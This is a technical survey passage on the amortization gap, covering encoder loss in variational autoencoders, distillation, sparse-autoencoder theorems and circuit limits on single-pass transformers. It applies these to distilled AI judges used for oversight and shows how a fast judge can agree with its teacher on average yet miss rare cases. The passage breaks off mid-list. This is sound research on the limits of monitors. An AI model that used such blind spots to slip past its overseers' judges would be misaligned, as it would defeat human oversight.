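# The amortization gap: errors of fast models trained to imitate slow deliberation

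## What amortization is and how its error is defined

Amortized inference saves computation in machine learning by training one neural network on many problems of the same kind, so that new answers don't have to be worked out by a slow procedure. The network produces each answer in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through its layers. This answer is usually somewhat worse than the one the slow procedure would have found, and the loss is called the amortization gap. The idea developed in Bayesian statistics, but it now applies wherever developers train a fast model to reproduce the output of a slow one. In one case that matters for AI safety, a slow AI judge reasons at length about whether another model's output is acceptable, and a fast judge trained on its verdicts returns a score immediately.

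### Solving each case, or training one network

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general setting, in which each input x defines a separate problem of finding the y that minimizes an objective f(y; x). For a walking robot, x might be the current joint angles and velocities, y the torques to apply, and f a measure of how badly those torques serve the goal. Per-instance optimization starts with a guess for y and repeatedly adjusts it until f stops falling, then starts over for each new x.

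Amortization replaces the loop with a network whose weights are fixed. Engineers can solve many problems the slow way and train the network to reproduce the solutions, or they can train it without solved examples by adjusting its weights to lower the average objective value of its own answers over the training inputs. The difference between these methods becomes important when the answers are verdicts. An amortized network can be much faster than the loop. In Amos's example, which uses images of handwritten digits, the network handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

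To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and here the computation used for training is spread over all the later uses. Amos traces the word to work on statistical inference, and notes that reinforcement learning had already been doing this under other names, since a learned policy is a network that outputs actions that could otherwise have been planned. An early source, *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014), studies human reasoning and credits earlier computational work by Stuhlmüller and colleagues. Gershman and Goodman observed that standard inference algorithms are "memoryless", meaning that they repeat the same computation every time they are given the same question. People don't seem to work like that. For example, someone who has once made out the dalmatian in a famous blotchy photograph sees it immediately from then on.

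Gershman and Goodman asked 146 people to guess which officers in a military hierarchy would defect to the enemy. A person's answer to a simple question predicted their answer to a harder one that contained it, but only when the simple question came first. Reusing an answer therefore carries over whatever was odd about it. Gershman and Goodman also warned that a stored inference may be inaccurate for a slightly different query.

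### The variational autoencoder and its two gaps

The standard example, for which the amortization gap was defined, is the variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate data such as images. It assumes that each observation x is generated from a latent variable z, a short list of unobserved numbers. For a handwritten digit, these might correspond to its shape, slant and thickness. The model has a prior p(z), which describes how common each z is, and a decoder p(x|z), which describes the images a given z tends to produce. Inference means finding which values of z could plausibly have produced a given image. The result is a probability distribution, the posterior p(z|x). Computing it exactly requires a sum over every possible z, which is feasible only for simple models.

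Variational inference approximates the posterior p(z|x) by choosing a family of manageable distributions, often Gaussians with independent coordinates, and looking for the member q closest to the posterior. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how close the two are. It is the average of log q(z) − log p(z|x) over values of z drawn from q, and it is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

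There is an obvious snag, since the formula contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. The way round it takes two lines of algebra, which Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, set out in full. For any z, log p(x) equals log p(x, z) − log p(z|x). Add and subtract log q(z), average over draws from q, and the right-hand side falls into two pieces:

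log p(x) = average of [log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + KL(q || p(z|x))

The first piece is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), written L[q]. It contains only quantities available from the model, so we can estimate it by sampling. Because the KL divergence is never negative, L[q] never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the observation. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, raising L[q] lowers q's divergence from the true posterior by the same amount.

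In the older, per-instance version, each observation gets its own mean and variance, which an optimizer improves step by step. Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai (2022), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, note that the number of parameters then grows with the dataset, and that the optimizer must run again for each new observation. The variational autoencoder instead trains one network, the encoder, to map any x directly to a mean and a variance. Machine learning has largely adopted this method, but according to Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Brain-like variational inference*, models of the brain have mostly kept step-by-step optimization.

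What does the encoder lose? Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the loss in two. Let q be the distribution that the encoder outputs for x, and let q* be the best distribution in the same family for that same x. Then:

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The left-hand side is the inference gap, the total difference between the bound and its ceiling. The first bracket on the right is the approximation gap, the loss that remains with the best member of the family, because the family may be too simple to match the posterior. The second bracket is the amortization gap, the additional loss from using the encoder's output instead of that best member.

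Suppose that for one image log p(x) = −90, the best Gaussian reaches L[q*] = −91.5, and the encoder's Gaussian reaches L[q] = −93. The inference gap is then 3. Of this, 1.5 is the approximation gap, which only a richer family of distributions can reduce. The other 1.5 is the amortization gap, which could be removed by a better encoder or by running an optimizer on that one image. Since these are natural logarithms, an amortization gap of 1.5 means that the encoder's lower bound on the image's probability is about 4.5 times smaller than the best Gaussian's.

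The amortization gap is the difference between two divergences from the posterior, not a distance between q and q*. An encoder's answer may therefore differ greatly from the optimizer's and still have no gap, if both have the same divergence from the posterior. The gap is also easier to measure than the total, because log p(x) cancels out of it. Cremer and colleagues find q* by starting from the prior and adjusting the mean and variance for a single image. They check the average ELBO every 100 steps and stop after ten checks in a row show no improvement. If the optimizer stops short of the true best answer, the measured gap is too small, so such figures are best read as lower estimates.

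### From posteriors to verdicts

Outside Bayesian statistics, the usual name for training a fast model on a slow one's answers is distillation. The slow model is the teacher and the fast one the student. The standard recipe, which Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, restate, adds two losses together. One is the ordinary penalty for getting the true label wrong. The other compares probabilities, and with t_j and s_j for the probabilities that teacher and student give to label j, it is

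−Σ t_j log s_j

up to a scaling constant, after a "temperature" setting has softened both sets of probabilities. If the teacher gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.8, the student's target is 0.8 and not a flat yes, so the teacher's doubts pass to the student along with its choices.

The same definitions can be applied to oversight. Let x be a question together with the output under judgment. The teacher is a judge that deliberates, either by writing out a chain of thought (reasoning steps before its answer) or by consulting several models, and reaches a verdict T(x). The student returns S(x) in a single forward pass. A loss between T(x) and S(x), such as the one above, then corresponds to the amortization gap. The approximation gap also has a counterpart: if the slow judge writes a page of reasons and the student can output only a number, the student can't reproduce the full verdict, however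 well it is trained. Beren, a researcher at the company Conjecture, made a similar distinction among AI systems generally in the forum post *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, with planning and tree search on one side and learned input-to-answer mappings on the other. He counted chain of thought as a very basic form of the former.

### Four errors that look alike

A distilled judge's error can come from at least four sources, each with a different remedy, and the wrong answer alone does not show which one caused it. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026), from a neighbouring field, separates these sources most carefully. It studies networks that are trained on synthetic tables and then take in a whole table of data and predict its missing labels in one pass.

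Some of the error comes from the teacher. Even the exact Bayesian answer has some error, because a finite table leaves some things uncertain, and Hülskamp and colleagues do not attribute that error to the network. A slow judge can also fail in worse ways, through bias or bad reasoning, and a perfect student would copy those failures. Giving the student more computation would not correct them. According to Beren's post, a direct optimizer with unlimited computation finds the best solution to the problem, whereas an amortized one converges on the best model of its dataset of solutions.

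A different failure occurs when no setting of the student's weights can represent the teacher's mapping. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) gives an example in which the network compresses a set of data points into the average of their features. The correct uncertainty depends on products of features, which the average does not preserve, so the uncertainty part of the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/n for n data points. If the network also keeps the averaged products, the rate improves to 1/n². Hülskamp and colleagues call this kind of loss "approximation error". The name is confusing because the loss is part of the amortization gap and unrelated to the approximation gap of the variational autoencoder. Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, address the same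 limit in variational autoencoders by letting a second network adjust the encoder's weights for each input.

The student may also be able to represent the mapping but fail to learn it in training. Hülskamp and colleagues divide this failure into estimation error, which comes from too few training examples, and optimization error, which comes from an optimizer that never reaches the best weights. In theory, estimation error should fall in proportion to the number of examples. There is no such guarantee that larger models or longer training will reduce optimization error. Stanton and colleagues isolated the optimization problem by distilling an image classifier into a student of identical architecture. The student had enough capacity, since the teacher's own weights would have been a perfect solution, but its predictions still differed substantially from the teacher's. The researchers identify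 difficulties in optimization as a key reason.

When an input falls outside what training covered, nothing in training constrains the network's output, which may be good or terrible. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which trains a network on simulated pairs of datasets, states that the approximation is valid only over the range that the simulator produces. Hülskamp and colleagues leave the amortization error undefined on tasks that the training distribution cannot generate, because no reference answer exists for those tasks.

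Training minimizes average error, so a student with limited capacity does best by fitting common inputs well, at the expense of inputs that appear in training only rarely. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, explain some human errors in this way. They propose that people adapt to the questions they usually meet. In an experiment, changing the mix of questions shifted whether people gave too little weight to new data or to prior knowledge.

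### Where the analogy stops

Researchers can estimate a variational autoencoder's amortization gap on any image, including one held out of training, by estimating the ELBO of the encoder's answer and then running the optimizer to see how much the ELBO improves. By construction, q* is at least as good as q, so the amortization gap is never negative.

Verdicts have no such standard. Running the slow judge on the same case shows whether the two judges agree, but not which is right when they disagree. The fast judge was also trained on the slow judge's answers rather than on verdicts known to be correct, which is the first of the two training methods Amos describes. The second can't be used unless someone can supply the correct verdicts.

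The gap between a student and its teacher can therefore be negative. Suppose, in an invented set of 1,000 cases with yes-or-no verdicts, the teacher is wrong on 100 and the student disagrees with the teacher on 50. If the teacher was right on 40 of those 50, the student makes 40 new errors, corrects 10 old ones and ends with 130. If the teacher was right on only 10 of them, the student ends with 70 errors, fewer than its teacher, even though the disagreement rate is still 5%.

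In the same-architecture experiments of Stanton and colleagues, the student sometimes beat its teacher, which they note is possible only because the student failed to match the teacher. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested student language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. They found that distillation raised the average performance of the smaller students by up to 10%, but that on mathematical reasoning there was no significant correlation between how well a student did and how often it agreed with its teacher.

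Agreement with the teacher still matters. When Stanton and colleagues used a teacher made of three networks, which a single student could not match, closer imitation went with higher accuracy. A slow judge worth distilling presumably also outperforms its student, since otherwise there would be little reason to run the slow deliberation. But high agreement can be misleading, because two models that are right in 75% and 95% of cases must agree in at least 70% of them, even if neither has learned anything from the other. A study of distilled judges therefore needs to measure both agreement with the teacher and accuracy against an independent standard, but many report only one.

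Several kinds of evidence bear on the size of the gap. Theorems establish what a single pass can compute, however the network is trained. Where a best answer for each input is computable, as in variational autoencoders, experimenters measure the gap directly. In board games, they can use the final result to compare a network with the search it imitates. Mathematics problems with known answers allow the same comparison between language models with and without written reasoning, and human labels allow it, less reliably, for judges. Where no reference exists, researchers can train several copies of a network and measure how much they disagree. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that the copies' average error equals the error of their pooled prediction plus a term that depends on their disagreement. Without a reference, researchers can measure only the disagreement term, so they can't detect a mistake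 that all the copies share, and copies distilled from a single slow judge can easily all share its mistakes.

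## Mathematical results on what a single pass can and cannot reproduce

Some of a student's error would remain even with unlimited training examples and a perfect optimizer. The student may not receive information that the teacher uses, or its layers may be too simple or too few to reproduce the teacher's computation. Theorems about each of these limits hold for every possible setting of the student's weights, which no experiment could test, but they rest on assumptions that a real judge may not meet.

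### Missing information

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference: When and Why?*, asked when an inference network can match per-instance variational inference exactly. They consider a dataset of observations x_1 to x_N, each with its own latent variable z_n, and some global parameters θ that all the observations share. Per-instance inference fits separate parameters ν_n for each z_n, while the network computes them as f(x_n). The gap closes if

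f(x_n) = ν_n* for every n,

where ν_n* is the per-instance optimum. Written this way, one obstacle is plain. If two observations are equal but their optimal answers differ, no function can return both, and a larger network is no help.

Whether this happens depends on which variables the model connects. Margossian and Blei prove that an ideal f always exists for what they call a simple hierarchical model, in which each z_n depends only on θ, and each x_n depends only on θ and its own z_n. Variational autoencoders have this structure, so their amortization gap could in principle be zero on the data used to fit them. The theorem also has a converse for models that treat all observations alike. If a pattern of connections guarantees an ideal f for every choice of distributions, the pattern is a simple hierarchical model. A few models with other structures also have an ideal f because of symmetries,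 but Margossian and Blei regard these cases as trivial.

The network does not need every value that affects the answer as input. In one of Margossian and Blei's examples, x_n is θ + τz_n plus noise of variance σ², and the best mean for z_n is τ(x_n − x̄)/(σ² + τ²), where x̄ is the average of the whole dataset. Every observation affects this mean through x̄, but x̄ is the same for all n, so training can store it in the weights, and three learned numbers are enough for a dataset of any size. But the stored average is specific to that dataset, and they leave open how accurate the network is on new observations.

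Their time-series example shows a gap that depends on the network's input. Each latent variable z_n comes from a Gaussian centered on the previous observation x_{n−1}, and x_n comes from a Gaussian centered on α(θ + z_n), both with variance 1. With θ = 0 and α = 1, the exact posterior for z_n is a Gaussian with mean (x_{n−1} + x_n)/2 and variance 1/2. If the current observation is 4, the correct mean is 2 when the previous observation was 0 and 5 when it was 6. A network that receives only the current observation must produce the same output in both cases. If the two histories are equally common, the best output is a mean of 3.5, which is off by 1.5 in each case. With these variances the KL divergence equals the squared error in the mean, so the amortization gap is 2.25 per observation, however large the network is. A network that also receives x_{n−1} can compute the exact mean by averaging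 its two inputs.

Margossian and Blei ran a version with θ unknown, on 1,000 simulated observations. A network with two hidden layers of four units each reached the per-instance optimum when given both x_{n−1} and x_n, but a network with 20 units per layer did not reach it when given only x_n.

In a hidden Markov model, z_n depends on the previous latent variable instead of the previous observation. Every observation therefore affects every z_n, by an amount that varies with the distance between them. Margossian and Blei conclude that in general no function of only part of the series is ideal. However, the example in their proof does not seem to work. With its flat prior on the starting state and 100 observations all equal to 1, every posterior mean is exactly 1. Fixing the starting state at 0 repairs the example. In a long series the optimal means are then about 0.62, 0.85, 0.94 and so on,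 rising toward 1. A network that takes only a few neighboring observations as input gets only 1s at every position, so its output cannot vary in this way. The repaired example also shows that a gap can be unavoidable but tiny. An observation's influence shrinks by a factor of about 0.38 with each step of distance, so a network that uses ten neighbors on each side would lose very little accuracy.

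This result matters for oversight when the slow judge gathers information. If the judge runs the code or looks up the cited document, while the student receives only the text, two cases with identical text can deserve different verdicts. The student then needs the missing input, because extra capacity can't replace it. If the slow judge only thinks for longer about the same text, this problem doesn't arise, because its verdict is, apart from random variation, a function of what the student also receives. The remaining question is whether a network of the student's form can compute that function.

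### A single layer and sparse codes

One case where the fast model's form is provably too simple comes from research on the internals of language models. Researchers often analyze a model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a small network meant to break the activity down into recognizable features. They assume that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and adding up the directions of the features present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a vision network. Adding the network's representations of an elephant and a pink ball approximates its representation of a picture containing both. Only a few features are present at once, so the list of every feature's strength, called a code, is sparse, meaning mostly zeros. This sparsity makes it possible to recover the code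 from fewer numbers than there are features.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) consider a code made up of N features, of which at most K are active at once, with K at least 2. A linear map compresses the code into M measurements, where M is smaller than N but at least about K log(N/K). The map must roughly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors, so that different codes stay apart. Under these conditions, by the theory of compressed sensing, a slow procedure can recover the code, up to the signs of its entries. O'Neill and colleagues prove that no standard sparse autoencoder has an encoder that can recover every code, because the encoder has only one linear step, followed by a nonlinear one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

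The paper illustrates the case of three sources (the features) and two measurements. With at most two features active, the valid codes lie on the three coordinate planes in three-dimensional space, so (1, 1, 0) is valid and (1, 1, 1) is not. Compression flattens these three planes onto one. The encoder's linear step can tilt and stretch that plane but can't separate it back into three, so the step that sets negative values to zero would have to do this.

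For example, suppose that strengths can't be negative and that the three features point in directions 120 degrees apart on the sheet. Every point then lies along one direction or between two neighboring ones, so its code is unambiguous. A natural encoder measures how far the point extends in each direction and replaces negative values with zero. For feature 1 alone, the raw outputs are (1, −½, −½), which become (1, 0, 0), the correct code. For features 1 and 2 together, the raw outputs are (½, ½, −1), which become (½, ½, 0), half the correct strengths. Doubling the weights corrects the pair, but then a single feature gets a strength of 2 instead of 1.

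No other choice of weights does better on all codes, because the linear step's response to two features is the sum of its responses to each. Feature 2 alone must leave output 1 at zero or below. If it pushed output 1 below zero, output 1 would be too low whenever features 1 and 2 were both present, so its effect on output 1 must be exactly zero. The same is true for every pair of features. The linear step would therefore have to recover three independent features from only two measurements, which is impossible. The general proof repeats this argument for N features and M measurements.

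Adding layers removes the obstacle. In the example, the correct rule is to take two-thirds of each raw output and subtract the smallest of the three results, which gives (1, 0, 0) for the single feature and (1, 1, 0) for the pair. This rule requires comparing the outputs before answering, which extra layers can do. O'Neill and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to single-layer encoders and say that multi-layer or iterative methods can come close to the best recovery.

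The theorem is compatible with earlier proofs, by Rangamani and colleagues in 2018 and Nguyen and colleagues in 2019, that simple encoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues argue that those proofs assume random codes and an encoder that starts close to the true feature directions, and that they require only an approximate answer or a high probability of finding the active features. The O'Neill theorem, by contrast, concerns exact recovery of every code. The encoder in the example recovers single features perfectly but gets the strengths wrong on pairs, and it omits the weaker feature when that feature is less than half as strong as the other. If 95% of inputs contained one feature, all of the error would fall on the other 5%. The theorem does not establish how large or frequent the errors are, but in the accompanying synthetic experiments, per-input sparse coding recovered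 codes better than the encoder.

### Too few steps

The single-layer theorem doesn't apply to judges built from language models, because they have many layers. These judges are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and their number of layers sets a different limit. In a single forward pass, each layer works on the results of the layer below, so a longer input adds parallel work but no consecutive steps.

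Complexity theorists study this limit with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal has to pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially. These circuits use NOT gates, along with AND, OR and MAJORITY gates that can take any number of inputs. Counting, multiplication and sorting belong to TC⁰. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one pass of a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of digits in its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

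*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for transformers that use a fixed number of digits and round after every addition, as real hardware does. These transformers stay within AC⁰, which lacks MAJORITY gates. AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s, which has been proved without further assumptions.

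A chain of thought lifts the limit because each written token becomes input that the next pass can build on. For any circuit with T gates, Li and colleagues construct a constant-depth transformer that computes the same function in T written steps. At each step, it looks up the two values that the next gate needs and writes that gate's output. With polynomially many steps, such transformers can therefore solve every problem that has polynomial-size circuits. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes a related result by Merrill and Sabharwal, that transformers with polynomially many steps solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

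In this theory, chains whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length do not enlarge the class of solvable problems, because a constant-depth circuit can try every possible chain in parallel. For chains about as long as the input, the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) gives an upper limit of quadratic time, under an idealized form of attention. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues store the circuit's wiring in the numbers that mark each token's position, and nothing guarantees that training would find such a solution.

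The standard test problem is to work out where five cups end up after being rearranged n times. This is easy for a model that writes down the arrangement after every move, but a model that answers without writing can't simply tally the moves, because their order matters. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class of problems solved by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it in a single pass at every length. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers on it, those without a chain of thought mostly scored around 20%, no better than guessing at random among the five positions.

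TC⁰ is widely conjectured to be smaller than NC¹, but this has not been proved, and *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still listed the question as open in September 2026. AI systems have since produced results on other questions in the area. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which concerns circuits that add and multiply. In October OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other lower bounds depend. Neither result decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. Even if the refutation holds, it may change little in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. A proof that TC⁰ equals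 NC¹ could be similarly irrelevant to real transformers in practice if the constant-depth circuits were enormous.

Some limits on transformers do not depend on the conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first unconditional limits for multi-layer transformers of the kind used in language models. They derived these limits by treating the layers as communicating over channels of limited bandwidth.

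### Hard inputs and ordinary inputs

A theorem that no single pass can solve a problem guarantees only that any single-pass network fails on some inputs. Suppose each instruction in the cup game has a 10% chance of being "put the cups back where they started". Then only the moves since the last reset matter. A network that can follow 30 moves fails only if the last 30 instructions contain no reset, which happens about 4% of the time. So it is right on at least about 96% of inputs, although the problem is still as hard as the original in the worst case, because some sequences contain no reset.

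To deal with ordinary inputs, He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that constant-depth circuits of a given size can reach over the task's inputs. The ceiling can be close to 1 even for a problem these circuits cannot solve in the worst case, but other problems are hard on nearly all inputs. If the cup game uses only the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps, and draws each move at random, then for long sequences the ceiling is barely above 1/60, the accuracy of guessing. The proof assumes a slightly stronger version of the TC⁰ conjecture and works by disguising a given sequence as a random one. It inserts a random rearrangement after each move and undoes it before the next. The insertions cancel out, but once each is merged with its neighboring move, the sequence looks completely random. A circuit that beat guessing on random sequences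 could therefore solve any sequence by pooling its answers over many disguised copies.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on this game. With a chain of thought, four-layer models were perfect on sequences of up to 128 moves. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.7% for guessing. Models trained without a chain could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. So a fixed network can do a lot of serial work on short inputs, and the theorems don't determine the length at which a particular network will fail. On an easier set of moves, the models trained without a chain reached only 25% accuracy on long sequences, even though a single pass could in theory be perfect.

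He and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to students distilled from models that write chains of thought, because such students still answer in one pass. They also analyze one-pass reward models, which score outputs for training or selection. Such a model can check all the steps of a solution in parallel if the solution shows its working and each step follows easily from a few earlier ones. Checking can be as hard as solving when the solution gives only the final answer. In the cup game, for example, a model that could check a final answer in one pass could also find the right one by testing all 60 possible answers at once. A one-pass reward model therefore has a better chance of judging an output correctly when the output includes its reasoning, provided there are no large gaps between steps.

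Nobody has computed the ceiling on how well a single pass can judge whether an answer is honest or harmful. Guardrails are among the decisions that He and colleagues consider suited to a single pass, but they infer this from how developers use one-pass models and do not prove it.

### What a good average allows

A student can match its teacher very well on average but badly on a particular kind of case. Suppose there are 1,000 answers that each cite a source, and the sources are included in the input. The teacher, a slow judge, reads the sources, while the student has learned a shortcut based on how the answer is written. In 980 cases the shortcut gives the teacher's verdict. The other 20 are of a rare kind, in which the source only partly supports the answer. The teacher rejects 15 of these and accepts 5, while the student accepts all 20. The student therefore agrees with its teacher on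 985 of the 1,000 cases, or 98.5%, but on only 5 of the 20 rare ones, or 25%.

In general, if the overall disagreement rate is ε and a group makes up a fraction π of the cases, disagreement within the group can be as high as ε/π. The example reaches this limit, since 1.5% divided by 2% is 75%. To guarantee 95% agreement on a group that makes up 2% of cases, overall agreement would have to reach 99.9%.

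The bound allows this concentration but does not predict it. If the 15 disagreements were spread evenly, we would expect fewer than one among the 20 atypical cases. The usual training loss also works against concentration, because it penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose the student always gives its own verdict a probability of 99%, and the teacher is certain. Each of the 15 errors then adds 4.6 to the loss and each of the 985 correct verdicts adds 0.01, so the errors account for almost seven-eighths of the total. Further training therefore pushes strongly toward correcting them. It may still fail if there are too few such cases to learn the right rule from, if the student lacks spare capacity, or if the rule requires more steps than a single pass can take.

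The average also depends on the mix of cases in the test. If partly supported answers rose from 2% to 20% of the total, the same student would match its teacher on only 85% of cases.

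## Experiments that measure the size of the gap

The theorems do not determine how large the gap is in a trained network. Most direct measurements of it come from variational autoencoders and sparse autoencoders.

### Gaps in variational autoencoders

Cremer and colleagues first measured the gap in 2018. They trained variational autoencoders on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and color photographs with each color channel of each pixel reduced to on or off (3-bit CIFAR). For the first two sets, the encoder had two hidden layers of 200 units, and the latent variable had 50 dimensions. They compared the encoder's ELBO, the ELBO that an optimizer reached on each image separately, and log p(x).

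Nobody can compute log p(x) exactly for these models, so the researchers used two lower bounds and took the higher. The first is the logarithm of the average of p(x, z)/q(z) over 5,000 values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The second comes from annealed importance sampling, which moves samples from the prior toward the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions. To check the second bound, they ran annealed importance sampling on images the model had generated. Because the z that produced each image is known, the procedure can also run backward to give an upper bound. The upper and lower bounds differed by at most 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and by at most 1 on 3-bit CIFAR.

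The results below are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The "flexible" models replace the encoder's Gaussian with a richer distribution, made by passing Gaussian samples through learned invertible transformations.

| Images | Encoder's distribution | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 49% |
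| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 73% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 96% |

With Gaussians, the approximation and amortization gaps are about equal on the MNIST digits, but amortization accounts for most of the loss on the harder images. Part of the increase on 3-bit CIFAR comes from its larger images, which contain 3,072 binary values each, compared with 784 in the other two sets. But the amortization gap per binary value also grows with difficulty, from about 0.002 nats on MNIST to 0.005 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.012 on 3-bit CIFAR. On 3-bit CIFAR, the flexible distribution nearly eliminates the approximation gap, but the amortization gap is slightly larger than with Gaussians.

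These are averages over training images, and the samples were small because optimizing each image separately takes a lot of computation. Cremer and colleagues used 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but only 100 from 3-bit CIFAR, so the CIFAR gaps, which are the largest, are also the least certain.

### The encoder's capacity and the generator's adaptation

When the researchers enlarged the encoder's hidden layers from 200 units to 500 and retrained the Gaussian models, the amortization gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. But retraining also changed the decoder, and therefore the posteriors the encoder had to match. To avoid this, they froze a trained MNIST decoder, discarded its encoder and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with a Gaussian output and about 13 nats with either of two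 more flexible distributions. The flexible distributions' extra parameters evidently compensated for some of the encoder's limitations, so a more flexible family of distributions can reduce the amortization gap as well as the approximation gap.

None of these figures separates what the encoder cannot represent from what it failed to learn. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026), a study of statistical models for repeated measurements, separates them by dividing the inference gap into three parts. It uses "amortization gap" only for the difference between the per-instance optimum and the best ELBO that any setting of the encoder's weights could reach. The difference between that best ELBO and the trained encoder's ELBO is the "optimization gap". Cremer and colleagues' amortization gap is the sum of these two gaps.

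Their approximation gaps also depend on the generator, which adapts to the encoder's distribution during training. In the MNIST model trained with Gaussians, the best Gaussian for an image falls 1.43 nats short of log p(x) on average. In the model trained with the flexible distribution, it falls 24.6 nats short. Training with Gaussians evidently gave the first generator posteriors that a Gaussian fits well. Generators with more layers adapted better, and the approximation gap fell from 3.90 with no hidden layers to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four. So a small approximation gap doesn't mean that a Gaussian would have fit well without this adaptation. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) describes the adaptation as a drawback, because accommodating a limited encoder makes the generator more limited too.

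Gaussian process regression, a method for predicting a curve from a few noisy points, has neither complication, because a formula gives the exact posterior and no generator adapts. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* reports gaps of only 0.0082 nats with 50 points and 0.0014 nats with 500 for an idealized encoder that averages three features per point. A trained network did less well on a related test. The correct uncertainty depends on the points' horizontal positions, not their heights, but the network's uncertainty changed when the heights were redrawn. This error was about as large with 1,000 points as with 5.

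### When a smaller training gap is worse

An encoder can also overfit, matching the optimizer closely on training images and poorly on new ones. Cremer and colleagues tracked the approximation and amortization gaps during training on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images, using samples of 100 training and validation images. The approximation gap was roughly the same on both sets, so the additional loss on new images came from amortization. A model with a larger encoder and one with a flexible distribution reached similar log p(x) on validation images, but the model with the larger encoder had a significantly lower ELBO.

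Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, went further and argued that developers should sometimes restrict the encoder on purpose. They rewrote the training objective of a variational autoencoder as

average of log p(x) − the smallest average of KL(f(x) || p(z|x)) that any permitted encoder f can reach.

The second term penalizes generators whose posteriors the encoder cannot match. Allowing fewer encoders makes this penalty stricter, which can keep the generator from fitting chance features of the training set. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input image but still scores the output against the original image. They prove that the best such encoder, given unlimited capacity, gives each image a compromise between the posteriors of nearby training images, with closer images counting more, so similar images get similar outputs.

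On MNIST test images, the ordinary model had a total inference gap of 8.54 nats and a log p(x) of −86.93. Using noise in half of the penalty reduced the gap to 6.34 and raised log p(x) to −86.46. A larger encoder increased the gap to 11.32 and lowered log p(x) to −87.43. On Caltech 101 Silhouettes, a set of object outlines, noise reduced the gap from 28.90 to 23.40. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters, the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, although log p(x) improved by about 1 nat.

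These results are consistent with the benefit of larger encoders in the earlier experiment, because that experiment concerned training images. They show that minimizing the gap on training data is the wrong goal if the encoder will have to handle new inputs. However, Shu and colleagues chose datasets small enough for overfitting to be a problem, and too much noise made the results worse. They also measured the total inference gap, so their figures don't show how much of each change came from amortization.

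### Sparse autoencoders

Besides proving a theorem about sparse autoencoders, O'Neill and colleagues tested encoders on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 measurements and 3 features active at a time. Because they generated the data, they knew the true codes and the true dictionary (the set of feature directions). They scored the encoders by pairing each learned feature with a true one and averaging the correlations between their strengths, so a perfect score is 1.

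They compared four ways to obtain a code:

- the standard single-layer encoder
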